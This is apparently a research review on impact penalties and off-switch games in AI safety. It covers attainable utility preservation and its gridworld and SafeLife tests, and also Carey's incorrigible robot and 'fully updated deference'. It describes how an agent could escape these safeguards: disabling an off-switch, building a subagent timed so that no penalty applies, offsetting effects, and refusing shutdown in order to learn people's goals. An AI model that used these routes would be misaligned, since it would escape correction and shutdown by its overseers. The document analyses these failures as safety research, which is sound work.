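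Hassanzadeh and colleagues' result weakens one step of Yudkowsky's argument, although they were not studying impact penalties. For large-scale weather, the model that forecast better showed weaker effects from small disturbances, whereas Yudkowsky assumed that a more accurate model would show more connections between an action and everything else. An agent using that model could improve its forecasts without every action appearing to change the world's weather. The problem could return with a later model that captured the small processes and also forecast well.

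### Using chaos on purpose

An agent with a good model could also produce chaotic effects deliberately. Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, tried this on a simulated cyclone. Every hour for three days, their controller estimated the storm's state from noisy observations and 100 simulations, forecast one hour ahead, and chose where to remove water vapour near the sea surface. The storm weakened in five of six experiments. The most effective places were about 250 kilometres from its centre, and the area of each intervention could be less than 1,000 square kilometres, compared with roughly 100,000 in an earlier study of ocean cooling.

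The experiment shows that steering a chaotic system doesn't require a long forecast. A controller can make a small change, observe what happens and correct itself an hour later. Sawada and colleagues make clear that this is not a practical way to stop hurricanes. The changes they simulated would mean cutting evaporation by about 25% to 50%.

Whether an impact penalty would catch this depends on how the agent calculates the penalty. An agent that forecasts the result of its whole three-day plan will predict a weaker storm and incur a penalty for the change. If it judges each intervention by a one-hour forecast, it may predict only 72 small effects. A penalty that has already reached its maximum because of accidental effects is even less useful, because the agent will rearrange the world's storms whatever it does and incurs no extra penalty for choosing where they go.

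### Offsetting

Penalties can also give an agent a reason to cancel its effects by doing further harm. In the discussion of Armstrong's 2012 post, Yudkowsky imagined a question-answering AI whose "yes" makes somebody sneeze. The sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. When the AI realises this, it breaks out of its box and destroys Florida, imitating the hurricane as closely as it can, so that the world is as it would have been if the AI had never been switched on.

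Christiano replied that an AI can always choose to do nothing. If $u$ lies between 0 and 1 and inaction has no penalty, the AI will never choose a plan whose expected penalty is above 1. Designers therefore need a measure that gives a penalty above 1 to breaking out and rebuilding Florida's weather by force. Armstrong added that the penalty should be the largest deviation at any moment, so that an AI can't avoid it by seizing power and then undoing the changes.

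These replies work well if the AI foresees the hurricane before it answers, since it can then stay silent. They work less well if its model improves afterwards, because it can't take back the sneeze and doing nothing no longer avoids the penalty. Under Armstrong's rule, a large deviation that the AI can't avoid would also let it make any further deviation of the same size without penalty. An AI with a poor model would never have connected the sneeze to Florida, so in this case better prediction makes the penalty dangerous.

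Naiff and Goel discuss a different baseline, in which the agent compares each action with doing nothing from now on. This removes the reason to undo the effects of its earlier actions, because the baseline already includes them. But doing nothing can be unsafe, since a self-driving car that does nothing as it enters a bend will crash. The agent may also leave effects in place that people want undone. For example, a robot that opens the door on its way out to buy groceries may not close it.

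### Predicting which changes people would mind

Christiano doubted that anyone would find a clean definition of impact. In his exchange with Yudkowsky on the page *Low impact*, he proposed that an agent learn to predict which changes a person would call problematic if asked, and avoid those changes. An agent that can learn what a "big change" is can use that concept to make these predictions. If 1% of big changes are important, the agent can predict at least as well as it would by giving every big change a 1% chance of being important.

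Christiano's proposal reverses the relation between prediction and safety in Armstrong and Levinstein's footnote. In the footnote, a poor predictor predicts little difference between the two worlds and gets a small penalty. In Christiano's proposal, a poor predictor is unsure what people would object to, so it flags many changes as possibly problematic. As its predictions improve, it can stop flagging harmless changes while still flagging those people would object to.

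Yudkowsky objected that people can check only a limited number of flagged actions. Suppose ten people can each make 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones per day, or 440 in all. If the agent ranks a catastrophic action as the 1,000th most worrying, nobody will check it. Christiano's agent is therefore safe with a poor model only if it holds back every flagged action until someone has checked it, and an agent that flags thousands of actions a day would then get very little done. Better predictions would make the agent both safer and more productive if they move the catastrophic action up the list.

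Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed more deeply about what the agent would learn. Christiano thought that learning had a better track record than definitions written by hand. Yudkowsky worried that a learned idea of "problematic" would fail in some strange case once the agent had new options, much as the right pattern of static can fool an image classifier. Christiano was most concerned about the change from a weak agent with dumb plans to a smarter one with cleverer plans, including plans partly optimised to look low-impact. Predicting people's answers more accurately would not stop such a plan if people saw nothing wrong with it when asked.

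## Penalties on changes in what the agent could achieve

An impact penalty based on the state of the world needs a list of the changes that matter, whether designers write the list or the agent learns it from people. Alex Turner, then a doctoral student, proposed a penalty in 2018 that doesn't need such a list. In a post on his website, TurnTrout, he argued that impact is a change in someone's ability to achieve goals. Making one paperclip leaves almost all other goals achievable, while turning the planet into paperclips leaves very few. It is hard to calculate what people could achieve, so Turner used the agent's abilities as a stand-in for people's.

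### Counting reachable states

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, had already proposed a penalty based on which states of the world an agent can still reach. Number the possible states from 1 to $N$. Let $c_i$ measure how easily the agent can reach state $i$ from where it is now, from 0 (never) to 1. Let $b_i$ measure the same thing from the baseline, for example the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states:

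$$\text{RR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(0,\; b_i - c_i).$$

Suppose a room contains two vases, each intact or broken, which makes four states. With both vases intact, the agent can still reach all four. Breaking one vase puts two states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both puts three out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to avoid breaking the other.

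The penalty depends on how the model divides the world into states. Suppose a finer model also records whether the floor has a permanent scuff mark. Scuffing the floor now puts four of the eight states out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5, the same as for breaking a vase. Turner made this objection in his 2018 post, and a contributor to the LessWrong discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* wrote that relative reachability had shown how much human judgement must go into describing the states before counting them means anything. The penalty is also hard to compute exactly. The calculation compares every pair of states, so Krakovna and colleagues could run it only in *gridworlds*, tiny simulated worlds made of squares.

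### How attainable utility preservation works

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) replaces the states with goals. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the agent a reward function $R$ for its task and a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$. The agent tracks how well it could achieve the auxiliary goals but doesn't pursue them.

It does this with *Q-values*. The podcast AXRP (2021) explains a Q-value as a measure of how well you can achieve your goal if you take a certain action in your current state. More exactly, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect under $R_i$, counting later rewards for less, if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursues $R_i$ as well as possible. If $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing, the penalty is

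$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

Rewards have no natural unit, and doubling every auxiliary reward would double this sum without changing any goal. The agent therefore divides it by a scaling term and subtracts the result from its task reward:

$$\text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing), \qquad R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\text{SCALE}(s)}.$$

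The weight $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is. Designers can also use the penalty of some mild action as the scaling term.

In an example from Turner's 2018 post, an agent's task is to paint a square of floor, and it can also walk through a one-way door into a closet. It has four auxiliary goals: floor painted, floor unpainted, agent in the closet, and agent outside it. If it does nothing, all four stay achievable, so let SCALE be 4. Painting rules out one goal, and entering the closet rules out two because the agent could then neither paint nor leave. With $\lambda = 1$, painting earns $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$, entering the closet earns $-0.5$, and doing nothing earns 0, so the agent paints the floor and stays out of the closet.

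The agent makes a new comparison with inaction at every step, which removes the incentive to offset its earlier effects. The penalty counts gains in attainable utility as well as losses, so unlike a penalty on losses alone, it penalizes the agent for preventing a shutdown. Preventing a shutdown raises the agent's attainable utility for nearly every goal, because an agent that has been switched off can achieve nothing.

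Suppose the agent believes with probability $p$ that somebody is about to switch it off. In Turner's version of the example, disabling the switch raises the attainable value of each auxiliary goal from $1-p$ to 1. He divides the average change by 0.5, the impact of a small reference action, so the penalty is $2p$, while the agent can gain at most $p$ on its main goal. At $p = 95\%$, the penalty is 1.9 and the gain is at most 0.95; at $p = 0.1\%$, they are 0.002 and 0.001. Better forecasts of what people will do scale the penalty and the maximum gain by the same factor, so they don't change the decision as long as the reference impact stays fixed.

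### Why nobody has to list the variables

Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, and breaking a machine interferes with making any product it could have made. Turner and colleagues hope that abilities are correlated in this way across most goals, including whatever goal the designers should have specified. If so, an agent that preserves its ability to pursue a few arbitrary goals will usually preserve its ability to pursue the important ones too, without anyone having to specify which variables matter.

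Penalizing changes in what the agent could achieve also gives some protection against the butterfly effect that ruins state-based penalties. If a robot's movements change next year's storms, but it could still stack pallets and clean floors just as well, those auxiliary goals add nothing to the penalty.

For goals that do involve the weather, better prediction can raise the penalty, and greater control can then remove it. Suppose the auxiliary goal is "rain in Dhaka on a chosen day next spring". An agent that can't foresee how its next step affects the rain might put the chance at 30% whatever it does, so the penalty is zero. If it could foresee the effect perfectly but had no later opportunity to influence the weather, one step could move the attainable value from 0 to 1. If it could steer the weather all winter, it could bring about the rain whether or not it took that step, and the penalty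 would be zero again.

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) worry that better prediction may push the agent towards inaction. They don't recommend restricting the agent's predictions, because without them it couldn't avoid side effects.

### The gridworld experiments

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, each with one possible side effect. In *Options*, the agent could push a crate irretrievably into a corner, and in *Damage*, it could bump into a person. In *Correction*, an off-switch would end the episode unless the agent disabled it within two steps. *Offset* rewarded the agent for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, but the agent might then put the vase back. In *Interference*, the agent could stop a pallet on its way to a person. The agent earned 1 point for completing the task, and the researchers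 subtracted 2 from a hidden score if the side effect occurred.

Each of the 30 auxiliary goals assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state. Agents trained for 6,000 episodes with $\lambda = 0.67$. The full AUP agent could also look nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world.

| Agent | Worlds it failed |
|---|---|
| AUP with a perfect world model | None |
| AUP without a world model | Correction |
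| AUP penalising only losses | Correction |
| AUP compared with the starting state | Correction, Interference |
| AUP compared with never having acted | Offset |
| Relative reachability | Correction, Offset |
| No penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |

The top two rows bear directly on the effect of a better world model. Both agents used the same learned Q-values for the auxiliary goals, but only the one with a model could predict what would happen if it waited several steps.

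In Correction, predicting the shutdown makes the penalty for disabling the off-switch much larger. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent is on. If the agent does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the next step, so without predicting the shutdown, disabling it immediately appears to gain only one step of reward, and the penalty is 1. An agent that predicts the shutdown compares staying on indefinitely with being off, which gives a penalty of about 250 at the experiment's discount factor of 0.996. Foresight therefore strengthened the mechanism, although the experiment compared a perfect model with no model, rather than two models of different quality.

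Lindner and colleagues point out a weakness in evaluating an action by imagining that the agent takes it and then does nothing. An agent evaluating a jump this way could predict a crash because it can't include the landing in its plan. A more accurate world model would make that prediction more precise, but the agent would still be unable to plan the landing.

The number of auxiliary goals mattered less than one might expect. Five random goals were enough in Options, which supports the idea that abilities are correlated, at least in worlds this small.

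### SafeLife and the learned goal

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells. It can also destroy nearby green patterns, and its task reward does not penalise this. The side-effect score measures how much the final arrangement of green cells differs from what it would have been without the agent.

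A goal that assigned a random reward to each of billions of states would have been too complicated to learn, so the researchers built one auxiliary goal in stages. They first had the agent move at random for 100,000 steps. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, to reduce each observation to a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. Next, they trained a second network for a million steps to learn the Q-values for this reward. They then froze this network and trained the agent on its task for another 3.9 million steps, gradually raising $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.1.

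They compared the result with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

The single number represented whatever best helped the autoencoder reconstruct random observations, and nobody chose its meaning. An autoencoder trained on better data might learn a different number. The same formula would then protect a different set of abilities, with a $\lambda$ that the designers had tuned for the old one.

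Another version of the experiment, which replaced the autoencoder with a random weighting of a blurred image, gives some idea of how much this could matter. It cut side effects by 48% in the task with randomly appearing cells but did little when the agent was removing red cells. The comparison isn't clean, because the paper's settings list a constant $\lambda$ of 0.001 for this version. The researchers also found that side effects tended to rise when they trained on more environments. They suspected that one number could not encode so much variety, making the goal noisier and the penalty less meaningful.

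Freezing the encoder protects the penalty if learned representations drift as models improve, but it also leaves the early encoder's omissions uncorrected. Designers may also be unable to keep the encoder frozen for long. Lindner and colleagues note that an advanced agent might change its own features to predict better, and designers would then no longer control how detailed those features were.

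### Better estimates make the penalty less noisy

The Q-values are estimates, so errors in them can make the penalty inaccurate. Turner and colleagues' 2019 proof that the penalty converges during learning implies that if every Q-value is within $e$ of its correct value, the penalty for $n$ goals is within $2ne$ of its correct value. With 30 goals and errors of up to 0.01, the penalty could be off by as much as 0.6.

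These errors don't cancel out, because the formula takes absolute values. Suppose an action is harmless and the true difference for some goal is zero, but each of the two Q-values is equally likely to be 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low. Half the time the errors match and the estimated difference is 0. Otherwise its absolute value is 0.1, so the average is 0.05. Doing nothing has a penalty of zero, because the penalty measures each action against doing nothing. Noise therefore penalises everything except inaction, and a designer who lowers $\lambda$ to get the agent to act also lowers the penalty for real damage.

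An experiment on a related method supports the same conclusion. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) rewarded an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. In worlds without randomness, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. When the agent calculated the values exactly, it caused no side effects in three gridworlds. When a neural network approximated the values, the agent caused an average of 0.12 side effects per episode in a world with a vase, 0.22 in one with a box and 0.53 in a puzzle with two boxes. Some of the gap may have another cause, because the exact agents also used a different discount factor and had to earn their full task reward, while the approximate agents needed only 90% of it.

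### The scaling term shrinks the penalty

Because the penalty is divided by SCALE, the same gain in attainable utility is penalized less as the agent becomes more powerful. Take one auxiliary goal whose attainable utility can't exceed 1. If a weak agent does nothing, its attainable utility is 0.10, and some action would raise it to 0.19. The penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ is $0.09/0.10 = 0.90$. If a stronger agent does nothing, its attainable utility is 0.90, and some action would raise it to 0.99. The rise is again 0.09, but the penalty is now $0.09/0.90 = 0.10$.

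If the action also earns 0.5 on the main task and $\lambda$ is 1, the weak agent scores $-0.4$ and declines, while the stronger agent scores $+0.4$ and goes ahead. The stronger agent's penalty for a gain in ability can't exceed $0.10/0.90$, or about 0.11.

Turner thinks the second rise is also more dangerous. An agent might go from 0.5 to 0.9 by being useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but going from 0.9 to 0.99 probably means taking power away from people. The penalty is therefore weakest when the remaining gains are most worrying. Better plans and new options weaken the penalty, and so can a better world model, since an agent that predicts well can achieve more even when it does nothing for one step.

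The SafeLife version has no such scaling term, so it avoids this problem, but the designers then have to match $\lambda$ to the size of the Q-values.

### Turner's repairs

In *Scaling to Superhuman*, a 2020 post on TurnTrout, Turner tried to make AUP work for an agent intelligent enough to calculate its attainable utilities perfectly. He started with a single auxiliary goal, survival, which gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent is on. Gaining resources or avoiding shutdown helps an agent survive, so this goal seemed a good measure of power.

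If the penalty measures changes in the agent's ability to survive, a clever agent could get around it by building a machine that detects its attempts to survive and limits them to their original chance of success. Its measured ability to survive would stay constant while it gained power for its real task. Turner closed this gap by also using the main reward $R$ as the auxiliary goal, so that the penalty applies to any increase in the agent's ability to achieve $R$.

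The new penalty applied even when the agent was simply earning its reward, because a Q-value includes the reward from the current step. Turner removed that reward and compared only what the agent could achieve afterwards. He acknowledges that this is safe only if grabbing immediate reward is safe.

He then dealt with the shrinking by changing the divisor to what the agent would lose through one step of inaction, $V_R(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)$, where $V_R(s)$ is the most reward it could get from state $s$ onwards. If the action in the worked example is the best available, and we ignore immediate reward and discounting, both agents now get a penalty of $0.09/0.09 = 1$.

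Finally, he stopped penalising losses. Many modest plans leave an agent less able to pursue $R$ than the best plan would, and Turner wanted to allow them. The final penalty is

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb E[V_R(s')\mid s,a]-\mathbb E[V_R(s')\mid s,\varnothing],\;0\big)}{V_R(s)-Q_R(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $s'$ is the next state.

Turner checked this formula in the Correction gridworld, using agents without a world model. Under the original AUP formula, the agent disabled its off-switch whenever $\lambda$ was 1 or less. Its only substantial penalty was about $\lambda$, for finishing the level, which also earned a reward of 1. Under the repaired formula, the agent resisted correction only when $\lambda$ was 0.125 or less, because the formula penalized each step along the agent's best route to the goal.

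That is an improvement in one small world, but the repaired formula penalizes every step along the best plan by about $\lambda$, even if the plan is harmless. Turner left open whether it would produce useful, moderate plans in richer environments. The repaired penalty also stops protecting vases. If breaking a vase doesn't affect $R$, it doesn't affect the penalty, so the formula guards only against gains in power. Turner justified this with his *catastrophic convergence conjecture*, which implies that an agent with no wish to gain power has no incentive to cause a catastrophe.

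### Armstrong's objection

Stuart Armstrong found that an agent could get around the repaired formula by building a second agent, a *subagent*, to do what the penalty discourages. He gives the general argument in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*.

The agent must also avoid the penalty while building the subagent, which it can do by timing when the subagent starts to act. Suppose the subagent takes ten turns to build. If the agent finishes on time, the subagent is programmed to spend turn 11 holding the agent back, then start maximising $R$ on turn 12. If the agent pauses for one turn, it finishes on turn 11 and the subagent still starts maximising $R$ on turn 12. Building and pausing therefore lead to the same expected reward, and since the penalty depends on the difference, it is zero. Once the subagent exists, the agent can do nothing forever and incur no further penalty.

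Armstrong later argued more generally that an agent can undermine AUP if it can restrict its own future actions, because those restrictions change what counts as attainable. The plan works only if the two expected rewards match closely, so the accurate value estimates that remove noise from the penalty should also make such plans easier to find.

Turner basically agreed with the general version. His post had argued that an agent would have little reason to build a subagent that limited its attainable reward, since this would also limit what it could achieve under the penalty. But he accepted that the incentive to minimise changes in attainable utility was one of the main remaining problems. He still didn't expect it to be fatal, writing that the problems people said doomed AUP had usually turned out to be fixable design choices. He conceded that this one was probably harder, because none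 of his other repairs had fixed it.

### What Turner came to think of the research

On TurnTrout in 2020, Turner published his confidence in several claims. He was 65% confident that penalising gains in the agent's own attainable utility is the better approach for superhuman agents, and 65% confident that some version of AUP solves side-effect problems for subhuman agents across an extremely wide class of real tasks. He was 25% confident that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists.

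Even a formula that worked would help only if everyone kept using it. In another post on TurnTrout, Turner warned that if people knew how to build powerful AI but not how to align it, the first person to set the penalty too low or remove it could cause disaster for everyone. He valued the research mainly for clearing up confusion about what impact is.

By 2022 he was much more negative about AUP. Writing on TurnTrout about his doctorate, he called it "pointless" for aligning artificial general intelligence and said he should have stopped working on impact measures much earlier, though he still thought the SafeLife result was cool. He wrote that he had become more pessimistic about several older approaches without finding specific objections to them, and suspected that he had earlier been clinging to the hope that they could work. He did not base his change of view on a new flaw in AUP's formula.

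Turner later added notes to his AUP posts with a more specific criticism. He rejects the assumption that a reward function gives an agent its goal, and says that reward instead shapes a network during training. This matters for an agent like the one in SafeLife, whose penalty affected it only through training. If its world model improved afterwards, the agent would not recalculate the penalty, and its caution would depend on what it had already learned.

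Although Turner has lost interest in this form of penalty, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) still uses it, computing the penalty from the scores of outside evaluators instead of the agent's own values.

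## Deferring to people because of uncertainty about what they want

An impact penalty is a safeguard for an agent whose goal may be wrong. Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley proposed a different safeguard: building agents that are uncertain what their goal should be. Such an agent tries to do what a person wants, but it starts with only a probability distribution over what that might be. This *reward uncertainty* gives it a reason for *deference*, which means letting the person decide or switch it off when it could have acted alone. The worry is that an agent with a better world model will also predict what people want more accurately, leaving it with less uncertainty and so less reason to defer.

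### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the simplest version of this idea, an *assistance game* in which a human and a robot share a reward but only the human knows what it is. The robot is considering one action, worth $U$ to the human. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act without consulting the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

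A rational human allows the action if $U$ is positive and stops it if $U$ is negative, so waiting is worth $\mathbb E[\max(U,0)]$ to the robot. Without asking, the robot can only act if the action looks good on average and switch itself off if it doesn't, which is worth $\max(\mathbb E[U],0)$. The gain from asking is therefore

$$\Delta = \mathbb E[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb E[U],0).$$

$\Delta$ is never negative, and it is zero only when the robot is sure whether the action is good or bad. If the action looks good on average, $\Delta$ equals the chance that it is harmful multiplied by the average harm in those cases, because the human prevents that harm.

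Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a stack of old papers. It thinks there is a 90% chance that its owner wants them gone, in which case throwing them out is worth 2, and a 10% chance that they include something important, in which case throwing them out is worth −8. Throwing them out without asking is worth 1 on average, and asking first is worth 1.8, so the gain from asking is 0.8. If the robot learns enough to raise the 90% to 99%, that gain falls to 0.08.

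Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mostly work with a normal distribution. If the robot's belief has a positive mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain is

$$\Delta = \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma) - \mu\,\Phi(-\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability. With $\mu = 1$, this gives:

| $\sigma$ | Chance that the action is harmful | Gain from asking | Highest human error rate at which asking pays |
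|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 22% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | 0.4% |

Asking carries no penalty in the original game. If asking lowers the payoff by 0.05, perhaps because it interrupts the owner, the robot stops asking once $\sigma$ falls below about 0.85. At that point, it still believes there is a 12% chance the action is harmful.

The last column assumes that the human makes the wrong choice with a fixed probability, however much is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic human, who errs mainly when little is at stake. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that this human allows the action and $C$ the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Then

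$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

The first term is the benefit of asking someone whose answer depends on $U$, and the second is the loss from being overruled at random. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the first term disappears, but the second remains if the human still makes mistakes. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor.

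A better world model can reduce $\sigma$ in two ways, because $U$ depends on both what the action will do and how much the person will like the result. The robot may stop asking because it can better predict the action's effects, for example after learning to recognise a tax return, or because it better understands what the person wants.

Designers can't simply keep the robot very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss of usefulness grew when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) describes the same tradeoff. Too little uncertainty is also dangerous. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that with an imperfectly rational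 human, the robot will keep its off switch only if it has some uncertainty. A robot whose learned model outputs one best guess, with no measure of doubt, therefore has no reason to defer, even at the start.

### When obedience should decline

The off-switch game gives the robot a fixed amount of uncertainty. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) instead lets the robot learn from the human it serves. In each round, the human orders the robot to take an action, and the robot decides whether to comply. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, which for a car might include speed and comfort. The human knows the weights, and the robot estimates them from the orders it has received.

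"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. When the human sometimes gives bad orders, a robot that has learned how much weight the human puts on each feature of an action serves the human better by ignoring those orders. In simulations with 10 actions and 10 features, obedience fell, to the human's benefit, as the robot learned these weights, until it followed only the orders that were best.

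But it is good only if the robot considers the right features. When its model lacked features the human cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, but it still eventually learned the right weights. Understanding people better can therefore lower or raise obedience. More observations of the same person lower it, while a richer representation can raise it, presumably because the robot has more ways to make sense of a surprising order.

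Milli and colleagues also proposed a test for missing features. It applies to a robot that always uses the weights that make the orders it has seen most likely. After a single order, this robot should nearly always agree with that order, because some set of weights usually makes it the best choice. So the robot obeys for the first ten rounds and checks whether it would have chosen each ordered action if it had seen only that order. If it often wouldn't have, its model probably lacks some features and it should stay obedient. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

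Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, described an error that such a test would miss. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) Suppose the robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the robot always carries out the bad one. It therefore predicts every order perfectly during the trial period, passes the test, and carries out the bad action from then on. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every instruction to shut down.

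In Carey's main example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the robot's code changes the formula to $2 + 52\theta$, so the robot values the risky action at 2 or 54 when it is really worth 2 or −50. The faulty robot prefers the risky action for either value of $\theta$, so nothing it could learn about $\theta$ would change its choice. It loses 50 in 5% of cases, which is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. The human gains at most 2 in the other cases, so the robot does more harm than good on average.

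Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down. If engineers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average. The protection fails if the robot finds a route on which nobody can give the shutdown order. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify, rather than on the rest of the system being correct.

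### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's objection to reward uncertainty is that an agent that defers only because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned all it can, even if its code has no errors. He calls this *fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains it with an AI that considers three human goals equally likely: blue paperclips, red paperclips and yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The AI then rules out blue paperclips and considers the other two goals equally likely.

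Each outcome can be scored from 0 to 1 by how well it serves the correct goal, assuming that red paperclips are worthless to somebody who wants yellow staples. Continuing to make blue paperclips scores 0. Choosing one of the two remaining goals scores 0.5 on average, as does splitting production equally between them. If the AI lets people switch it off, they will pursue what they want themselves, perhaps less efficiently, and score, say, 0.7. Shutting down is therefore the best of these options. With a million possible goals instead of two, a guess would be worth almost nothing, and the case for shutting down would look overwhelming.

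But the AI has a sixth option, which is to refuse to shut down, find out which goal is correct, and then pursue it. If finding out lowers its score by 0.05, this option scores 0.95 and beats shutting down. Because the AI no longer has to guess, having a million possible goals doesn't protect anyone unless it makes the correct one much harder to find.

Making the goal impossible to learn wouldn't prevent this. The AI defers because it expects people's actions to reflect the correct goal, and if they do, it can learn the goal by watching them. If people's actions revealed nothing about the goal, the AI would have no reason to defer to them. Uncertainty that no evidence could remove doesn't help either, because the AI would maximise the average over the goals that remained possible, as if it had been given that average as a fixed goal.

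The AI can have a reason to resist shutdown while it still doesn't know what people want, if it can foresee that staying on will lead to 0.95 and shutting down to 0.7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted in their conclusion that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Measuring the AI's current uncertainty therefore isn't enough to tell whether it will defer, because two AIs could be equally unsure about staples and only the one that can predict its own learning would resist.

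Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that, for almost any settled goal, a sufficiently capable agent gains from making a human override less likely. An agent whose goal is human welfare would defeat its purpose by killing people, but it could make an override less likely without harming anyone. For a goal to count as settled, the agent must also believe that people's interventions won't correct its mistakes in pursuing it. An agent that knew exactly what its owner wanted but expected to pursue it badly could therefore still have a reason to accept oversight. A better world model would probably weaken this reason too, since the agent would make fewer mistakes.

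### Whether the trouble lies in the prior

Russell answered this argument in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*. He pointed out that an AI could become certain that people want a universe of paperclips only if its designers had given every other kind of goal zero probability in its *prior*, the probabilities it starts with before it sees any evidence. If the prior includes what people actually want, evidence should lead the AI towards it.

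This reply can be extended to a case where people really do want yellow staples. The AI correctly predicts a score of 0.95 if it stays on and 0.7 if people switch it off, so switching it off leaves them worse off by their own standards. The AI's refusal to be switched off harms them only if its predictions are wrong, and then the fault is in the prior or whatever else made its beliefs inaccurate. On this view, updating causes no extra problem.

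Russell also questioned whether the AI could stay on just to learn without asking. If watching people might use scarce resources or block a railway line, the AI can't be certain that they would allow it, so it would ask first. If watching is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell saw no problem. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can stop exploring while it is still uncertain, because it stops once it expects no further evidence to be worth gathering, and it can predict when this will happen. An example is the robot that stops asking when it still believes there is a 12% chance of harm.

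Russell added that a small mistake in the prior might not matter. He argued that if the AI's goal differed from the true one by 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit, which is probably far more than they could achieve without the AI. This is true if the 0.1% measures lost benefit, but not if the AI's goal merely agrees with people on 99.9% of everyday choices, because a powerful optimiser might find an extreme outcome among the remaining 0.1%.

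Christiano has given what I'd call the decisive rejoinder, were this a debate about whether uncertainty is a safety net.

He accepts that the problem is the prior, but many researchers want AIs that people can correct precisely because they don't expect to get the prior right. Getting it right would mean writing down a procedure for learning human values that gives the right answer with unlimited data, even though people make mistakes and often act against their own interests. Deference was supposed to protect people if that procedure was wrong. If deference works only when the procedure is right, reward uncertainty doesn't remove the need to specify values correctly. Yudkowsky made a similar point to Russell, saying that a perfect learning rule would produce an AI that people could trust to act alone, but that if the programmers left out one line of code, the AI wouldn't let them put it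 back.

As Christiano understands Russell's view, inferring human goals may be very hard in the limit, but cognitive science may keep pace with AI, so that designers always have a model of human values good enough for the AIs of the day. Christiano finds this plausible mainly as a stopgap, or if AI automates much of cognitive science. This approach would make safety depend on what Garrabrant called relative scale, because the model of human values would have to improve as fast as the agent's ability to act on it.

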